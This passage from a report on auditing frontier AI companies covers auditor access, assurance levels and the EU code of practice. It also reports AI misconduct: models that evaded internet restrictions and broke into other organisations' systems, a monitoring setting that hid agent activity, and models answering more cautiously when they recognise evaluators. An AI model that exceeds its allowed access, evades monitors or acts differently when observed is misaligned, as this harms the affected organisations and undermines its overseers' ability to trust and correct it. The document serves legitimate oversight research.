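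Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits mandatory for all developers of language models, but they recommend application audits only selectively. They considered adding governance audits of the companies that build applications, but decided there were too many such companies for this to be practical.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues, who build on earlier work on internal and layered audits, argue that the whole company is the most important level of analysis. An auditor who examines only one part can be right about that part and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

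*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A frontier developer has many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools that can do more than the public product. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI models in internal testing got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's public chatbot thoroughly without learning anything about that risk.

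*Configuration drift* happens when the company changes the system around a model after the audit. Suppose an auditor confirms that a bank's chatbot can't reveal customers' balances because it has no access to their accounts. A month later the bank connects the chatbot to its account records. The model is unchanged, but the auditor's conclusion is out of date, which is why Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

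Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse to help someone defraud a company, but the fraudster could ask for a list of the company's suppliers, an invoice template and a polite notice of new bank details in three separate conversations, where each request looks ordinary. But examining a model in isolation can also overstate the risk, because strong controls may keep it low even when the model shows worrying tendencies.

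The last error, *boundary mismatch*, is to assume that a company with a secure product also has good internal security. A developer might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but keep the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

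To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to consider a company's models and systems, governance, and computing hardware together. Hardware matters partly because a company might run a large unannounced training project. This goes beyond the three-layered approach, which concentrates on models the developer intends to release.

The four errors are strong reasons not to draw conclusions about a company from one product, but they don't show that a broader audit will find more. An auditor with three months for a whole company has less time for each system than one with three months for a single product. Brundage and colleagues allow for this in their scale of assurance levels, whose lowest level is an audit of one system over a few weeks.

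At the start of 2026, most outside assessments still focused on models, but some have since looked inside the companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about and that outside testing of a released model would have been unlikely to reveal. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

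Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### A permanent internal audit function

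An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Most large listed companies and banks have one, but a safety team isn't necessarily one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about their management of systemic risk, but lets them decide how to organise that assurance. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discusses four choices in setting one up.

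| Choice | Options | Main trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the technical systems around them, governance, or all three | Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer but can miss technical failures. |
| Staffing | Employees, employees with outside specialists, or an outside firm | Employees know the company and can work inside its security. Outsiders may be more credible but need access to sensitive material. |
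| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, after unexpected events, or continuously | Frequent audits give fresher findings but take staff away from other safety work. Continuous auditing needs costly automation. |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical material such as logs and model weights | More sensitive material allows stronger conclusions but does more damage if it leaks. |

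The Equifax breach of 2017 shows the danger of auditing governance alone. The credit agency had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had failed to fix. An auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied. Auditing only the technical systems can show whether a company would detect misuse of a model, but not whether it should have released the model. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three kinds of audit gives the most durable assurance, though it is also the most expensive option.

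Yearly audits are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A company on that schedule would release about three models between yearly audits. They recommend yearly audits for governance and other slow-changing areas, with more frequent ones for models and after serious incidents. An unplanned review of an urgent problem would take six to eight weeks, so it might still finish before the next release.

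They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The head could keep the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. This leaves open whether the company's own auditors are independent enough, and hiring specialists makes it harder to track who is responsible for each finding. A company can change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

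These recommendations rest mainly on auditing practice in other industries. Gomez and colleagues rate each option's costs and risks as low, medium or high, based on their own judgement rather than measurements from AI companies.

### A harmless model and a harmful customer

Suppose a letting agency rents a general-purpose language model to summarise applicants' letters and list who would live in each home. The summaries are accurate and polite, but the agency then turns away every family with children, which is generally illegal in the United States. Whose audit should find this discrimination?

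A model audit wouldn't find the discrimination, because the model works well. Even an audit of the developer's whole company probably wouldn't, because the developer receives requests for summaries and never learns who got the home. The functionality part of an application audit might also miss it if the agency told the auditor that it used the model only to organise paperwork. The impact part should find it, since the auditor would compare the applicants with the tenants and see that no families had been accepted. The agency's own audit is therefore the right place to find the discrimination, because the agency made the rule, holds the records and can change its behaviour.

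The developer still bears some responsibility. Raji and colleagues say designers should anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Mökander and colleagues expect developers to take proportionate precautions at the stages they control. Landlords were always likely to use a language model to sort applications, so the developer's auditor should ask whether its terms forbid unlawful discrimination, whether anyone enforces them, and what happens to complaints. If several rejected families wrote to the developer and nobody read their letters, the auditor should report this as the developer's failure, even though the model worked as intended.

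It could be more efficient to make the developer's auditor responsible for finding the discrimination too, since one audit might then protect applicants at hundreds of agencies. But the developer would have to collect every agency's letting decisions and personal details about the applicants. It would be less intrusive for the developer to require an impact audit from any customer that uses its model to help choose tenants.

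Without such a condition or a law, the agency has little reason to pay for an audit that would expose it. Selective use of application audits has this weakness unless the selection depends on how the decisions affect people, since even a small agency with an ordinary model can deny someone a home. Researchers could also test the agency without its cooperation by sending it pairs of similar letters in which only one applicant mentions children.

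## What an auditor must be allowed to see

How much access an auditor should have depends on the question. To find the letting agency's discrimination, an auditor needs the agency's records but not access to the language model's internals. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests has to look inside it.

### What each kind of access can settle

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and can train it further to see what changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box"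 access for material around the model, such as documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

The recruitment firm's program shows what each kind is good for.

| Access | An ethical question it can settle | One it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does a given CV drop when only the first name changes from a man's to a woman's? | Would the program treat some untested CV unfairly? |
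| Grey-box | Does it score that CV slightly lower even where the ranking stays the same? | Did the developer know? |
| White-box | Can a customer undo its training against sexist summaries with a few examples? | Do recruiters read the CVs it ranks low? |
| Documents | Did managers receive the low figure for women before launch? | Do staff follow the written policy? |
| Logs | Did women reach the shortlist less often last year? | Could the rejected applicants have done the job? |
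| Training records | Did the developer train the model on medical records? | Does the model now reveal them? |
| Staff | What did the person who approved the launch take "fair" to mean? | Is that person's account of the program accurate? |

White-box access sounds complete, but an auditor who had only the weights would never learn that managers had ignored a complaint.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit of an AI system needs at least black-box access, meaning the auditor can query the system and see its outputs. Queries give concrete evidence about the system a company has, while documents describe the one it meant to build. They also expose little of the company's technology, and the same test works on a points-based scoring table or a neural network. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave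 in practice, but this is true only if the company connects the auditor to the system its customers use and doesn't tamper with the answers.

### Why public openness cannot replace privileged access

If companies published more, perhaps nobody would need special access. The case that Brundage and colleagues make against relying on public disclosure applies well beyond the most capable systems. Step by step, it runs as follows:

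1. People who rely on a company's claims, or live with the consequences, need to know whether those claims are true.
2. Some of the evidence that would decide the matter is legitimately confidential.
3. Much of that evidence also takes an expert to interpret.
4. People who cannot check a claim themselves have good reason to believe it only if someone they can trust has checked it.

It follows that a trusted expert must see the confidential evidence on their behalf.

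Some information is legitimately confidential, such as applicants' CVs or a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. A letting agency may also want to hide its rule against children, but it has no right to. If a company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can use confidentiality as a reason to keep auditors out.

The need for expertise is easier to defend. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned that looking inside a system is different from understanding it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. For example, a lottery's published code may pick winners fairly, but a reader can't tell from it whether the organiser ran it once or kept running it until a friend won.

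Kroll and colleagues also proposed cryptographic methods by which a company could prove certain facts about a decision without revealing the confidential details. Where such a proof exists, no trusted expert has to see those details. Most ethical questions about AI systems can't yet be settled this way, so the argument for giving a trusted expert access still holds, but it could weaken as the methods improve.

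To rely on an audit, people who distrust the company must trust the auditor. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be to place trust well, which requires information that people can use to judge who deserves it. By that standard, an audit helps if the auditor is easier to judge than the company.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers spent six days at its offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Few readers could analyse the models' behaviour themselves, but anyone can use these facts to judge how much the investigation could find out.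 The need for confidentiality is therefore a reason to give auditors privileged access and publish the terms of the audit, since readers have no more reason to trust an auditor working under secret terms than to trust the company.

### How deep the access should go

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is insufficient. As far as the public knew at the time, voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary models had involved little else. They mainly argue that queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that there are none. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

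Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor with black-box access could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the replies on as many topics as time allowed. An auditor with white-box access could also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics to pander to, which would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than a list of balanced replies. In practice the auditor can try only some classifiers, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

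Further training, known as fine-tuning, gives more direct evidence. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can only ask the model questions would see it refuse harmful requests, but would not learn how easily a customer could remove those refusals. Access to material around the model, such as its training data, also matters. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

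Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques without measuring how much each kind of access improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured this in three experiments. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they got and how much of the target model they could see.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the earlier hiring example, with selection rates of 28 and 21 per cent, the gap would be 0.07. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smallest auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor measuring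 it should ask for more outputs.

Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In the second experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, detection stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditing network made. Access to the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised detection to roughly 0.69 on average. So an auditor who can't rule out tampering can't make up for limited access by asking more questions.

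The third task was to detect lies by four language models, and a little access to the models' internals helped a lot. On the same scale, an auditing network scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But the networks were trained on models that had been told to lie. On kinds of lies that were not in their training data, even the networks with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67.

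The fairness and tampering experiments used tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial systems. Auditors with better methods might also learn more from the same access. The broad pattern is still useful in negotiations over access. A recruitment firm may be justified in withholding its model's weights if the audit is about selection rates, provided that the auditor can read its logs and confirm they are genuine.

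### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted that chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives two exceptions: the company has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, they receive adequate access, which may include the model's activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards.

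Under the code, access should be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't specify what any of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
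| Meaning of "appropriate" | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| The model | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Also fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also activations and direct access to safety filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards | Also detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
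| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |

The code treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had been getting much less. They had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a new test or rerun a failed one.

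Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call the first level of access the minimum under the code, though they caution that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. Their reading may be too lenient. They infer best practice partly from what companies already provide, so companies could lower the standard by giving evaluators less. The code's examples of access also include activations, which the researchers place at the third level. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a proprietary model.

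The access levels are also designed for checking whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. None includes records of how customers use the model or whom their decisions affect. An auditor of the recruitment firm could have the highest level of access to the developer's model and still lack the log of applicants.

The wording was contested from the start. An earlier draft called for "non-restrictive" access, along with engineering support and a computing budget for evaluators. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that this went far beyond existing norms. It favoured alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws after release. Bug bounties are worthwhile, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model. The European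 Commission also has its own power to demand access to models, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Why companies resist

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Even if an evaluator is honest, a thief could steal their password and reach a version of the model with no safeguards. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has matched types of access to the risks they create, but acknowledges that its list is incomplete.

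Giving auditors access also raises privacy concerns, because the people whose details appear in logs and training data never agreed to an audit, and staff messages can mix safety concerns with personal matters. Audits can create legal risks too. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe how a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny may create documents that its opponents can use in court, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing.

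The work can be expensive. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and running the AI tools they used for the analysis cost roughly $400,000. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a company's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that exact repetition may be impossible where the tests depend on infrastructure the company can't share securely. The Forum regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work, which is reasonable, since a company's own engineers know its systems best.

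The objections to giving auditors access are mostly reasons to control how they see the evidence, and seldom reasons to withhold it altogether. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though rivals regularly try to recruit them. A contract can bar an auditor from joining a competitor for a year. Safeguards don't answer the objection about cost, because supervised rooms and vetted staff make an audit more expensive. A small recruitment firm might reasonably offer its logs and a week of interviews but refuse to build a secure laboratory.

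### Seeing the evidence without taking it away

The simplest safeguard is to have auditors work on site, where they can use the company's laptops in a locked room and leave their notes for inspection. On-site review is routine in other fields. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

On-site auditing of AI companies has been small in scale. One person carried out METR's three-week review at Anthropic, which found weaknesses including a single setting that, once changed, disguised an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. Working on site helps only if the company also gives auditors access to the right systems. The investigators at OpenAI were on site too, but they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

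A clean team restricts access further. Companies planning a merger use one to compare sensitive figures before the deal closes. A few people see the material in an isolated room or computer system that logs their activity, and nothing leaves without approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. The other auditors then have to rely on the clean team's account, so its members need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

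Remote access can work in a similar way. The company gives the auditor an imitation of the model and its data, the auditor uses these to write tests, and the company runs the tests on the real ones, so the weights never leave its servers. But the company controls the run and could alter the result.

Secure enclaves address that weakness. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. An evaluation inside one could go like this:

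1. The developer loads an encrypted copy of the model, and the evaluator loads an encrypted set of questions.
2. The enclave decrypts both internally and runs the questions through the model.
3. It releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.
4. It also issues a signed record identifying the model and the program that ran.

The developer can't learn the test questions and train the model to pass, and the evaluator can't copy the model. The signed record doesn't show that customers use the model that was tested, so the auditor must still compare that model with the one in service.

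*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first evaluation of this kind on a proprietary model close to the frontier. The evaluation was a single deployment. The largest models will need many protected machines working together, which the paper describes as the next milestone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite an earlier pilot that required all parties to be online at the same time.

With a cryptographic proof, no one would need to see a firm's scoring rules to check that it had followed them. Kroll and colleagues combined two tools to do this. On 1 January, the recruitment firm publishes a code, called a *commitment*, that fixes its scoring rules without revealing them, so any later change would be detectable. A *zero-knowledge proof* then lets the firm show that a particular score came from those rules while keeping them secret. A rejected applicant could confirm that the firm had scored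 her by the same rules as everyone else.

She would not learn whether the rules were fair. The firm could in principle also prove that its shortlisting ratio was above 0.80 in a sealed set of records, but the proof would be worthless if the records left out half the women who applied, so someone would still have to check them. Large models also pose a practical problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

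### When the company refuses

If the recruitment firm won't show its logs, the auditor should first ask why. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator. If the firm is worried about applicants' privacy, it could remove their names or let the auditor read the logs on site.

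The auditor can also look for other evidence on the same question. Researchers differ on how often this works. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that different kinds of access do not appear to substitute for one another, while Goyal and colleagues found that one resource can sometimes make up for another. The experiments suggest that the task matters. More queries can compensate for a hidden model when the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, but not when the firm may be faking the answers.

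If no other arrangement gives the auditor enough access, the report must state what the auditor asked for, what the firm refused and which conclusions this affects. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sensibly says that the report should let readers assess the quality and limits of the evaluation.

International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what financial auditors should do when evidence is missing. When the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which approves the rest and names the exception. When the possible effects are both serious and widespread, the auditor issues a *disclaimer*, which gives no opinion. If the firm withheld only its March logs, an auditor could report that it met the criterion in the other eleven months. If it withheld all of them, the auditor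 should decline to say whether the firm treated women fairly. The report should also state that the firm caused the disclaimer, because readers may mistake it for neutrality.

An *adverse inference* goes further and treats the refusal as evidence that the logs would have looked bad. Courts sometimes draw one when a party withholds or destroys evidence. Whether an auditor should do the same depends on how often innocent companies also refuse. Suppose that 20 in every 100 firms treat women unfairly, and that 60 per cent of those firms refuse to show their logs, compared with 30 per cent of the fair ones. Then 12 unfair firms and 24 fair ones refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a firm is unfair from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, but the firm is still probably fair.

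Now suppose the auditor offers to read the logs on site with the names removed, and only 5 per cent of fair firms still refuse. That leaves 4 fair firms alongside the 12 unfair ones, and the chance of unfairness rises to 75 per cent. Real auditors won't know these percentages, but the comparison shows why they should offer a safe way to inspect the logs before drawing any conclusion from a refusal. If the firm turns that offer down without a good reason, the auditor can fairly report that the refusal counts against it. The auditor should keep that inference separate from the findings, because the ratio can't be calculated without the logs.

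## How much confidence an audit's conclusion can carry

An auditor who receives every log still has to decide how firmly to state the conclusion. Accountants use two standard levels, called reasonable and limited assurance. The annual audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present a true and fair view. A review of half-year figures gives limited assurance. The auditor mostly asks questions and compares numbers, and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the figures are wrong.

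The recruitment firm could buy limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the firm's analyst and check that the published ratio matches the analyst's spreadsheet. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would recalculate the ratio from the raw log and compare the log with applicants' emails to see whether anyone was missing. If the analyst had left a thousand women out of the spreadsheet, the auditor would notice when recalculating the ratio, but not from the limited checks.

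### Finding no problem

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

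Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This supports a much stronger conclusion than the July search did, but the first scan would still have missed an incident without any of those signs. Outsiders have even less basis for confidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting incidents of this kind, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them.

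An audit that finds no problem is good evidence that there is none only if it was likely to detect a problem that existed. For simple tests, an auditor can estimate this probability.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 requests, drawn independently and at random from the kind it receives in ordinary use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that.

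If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is the release of somebody's medical record. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

Even the figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on some generous assumptions. If the 3,000 requests were 100 situations worded in 30 ways each, and the wording made no difference, the tester would have only 100 independent trials. The bound would then be about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures a day. If the person or program grading the replies noticed only half of the failures, the original bound would double to 1 in 500. The bound also applies only to ordinary use, so it is little help in predicting whether someone could deliberately find a request that makes the model fail.

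Small samples can also hide unfairness. In the earlier hiring example, the program selected 28 per cent of group A and 21 per cent of group B. Suppose an auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 590

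The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much the two selection rates vary by chance, and 0.07 is the gap between the two rates.

The company in that example had only 200 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, so the auditor had about a 27 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of seven points. The auditor would most likely find "no statistically significant difference", even if the program did favour group A. It would be more honest to report that the data fit anything from a three-point advantage for group B to a 17-point advantage for group A. Halving the gap to 3.5 points raises the number of applicants required to about 2,500 per group, which a small employer may never have. Its auditor could combine several years of records, or decline to give a conclusion.

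### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor cannot tell from a single sample whether a frontier developer manages its risks well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much auditors examine and how much they take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
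|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents, statements by staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
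| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, weaknesses unknown to the whole industry | Possibly early 2027, with large investments soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent audit teams, inspections at short notice | Ideally, no deception serious enough to matter | Possibly late 2027, with large investments soon |

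At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. "Found no evidence" is the wording of limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a short engagement an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. The auditor might report reproducing the company's own tests of a model and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. They would also check that the model they tested was the one customers use.

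An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything in the company and could claim "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments". AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Its conclusions should be strong enough to support a treaty between countries, though even an AAL-4 auditor could miss a weakness that nobody in the field has recognised.

Brundage and colleagues describe the procedures at the two lower levels as low-cost. The higher levels take up more of the company's capacity and expose more sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

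An auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level of assurance isn't a good mark for the company. The auditor's confidence is also separate from the strength of the company's claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls some dangers "very unlikely" and some protections only "somewhat likely" to work. An auditor could be highly confident that "somewhat likely" is the right description.

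### Which levels auditors have reached

By early December 2026 no published audit appears to have stated its AAL, so readers have to infer the level from what each auditor did. METR has published the most material for this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The assessment period was a month, which fits AAL-1, although an AAL-1 audit would not normally cover the risks of a company's own use of its models.

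METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the first in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and it falls short of AAL-1 because their only evidence was the company's internal version of the report.

For the second review, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This review comes closer to AAL-2, and the partial disagreement suggests that METR did more than repeat the company's account. METR published its two reviews of the same report 16 days apart,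 but the second deserves considerably more weight, which readers could see immediately if each review stated its AAL.

Nobody can have reached AAL-3 yet. It requires an engagement of several years, and the first embedded assessments took place only in 2026.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large sample does not support an audit's conclusion if the test measures the wrong property. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and *external validity* is the extent to which its results hold in real use. The EU's code of practice requires developers to demonstrate external validity in their model evaluations.

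An auditor might test the recruitment firm's program for fairness by swapping men's and women's first names on identical CVs. If the scores stay the same, the program doesn't react to names. But this program penalises gaps in employment, so it could pass the test and still shortlist women at 0.70 times the rate for men. Similarly, counting how often a chatbot says "it's your decision" would test its wording rather than its respect for autonomy.

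*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to say what the definition leaves out. It also advises them to read test questions themselves where possible and to consider whether the model might have seen the questions in training. The guide warns that automatic grading tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, so it recommends comparing the machine's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This advice is good for ethical audits too, but the guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, which an ethical auditor usually needs more.

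External validity is harder to achieve when a model can recognise a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor can't easily tell when a model has done so.

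If a model behaves better when tested, 3,000 trials without a failure put a bound only on its failure rate in tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can use records of real use to estimate how often known failures occur, and deliberate tests to look for new ones.

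### Conclusions that expire

METR published its second review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of 110 days for the usual gap between major models, so a careful conclusion can be out of date almost as soon as it appears.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and define which changes are large enough to matter. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes, and a large one would suspend or downgrade the certificate pending review. Between scheduled reviews, the auditor would monitor the system's behaviour automatically. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

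When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it promised to publish another review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

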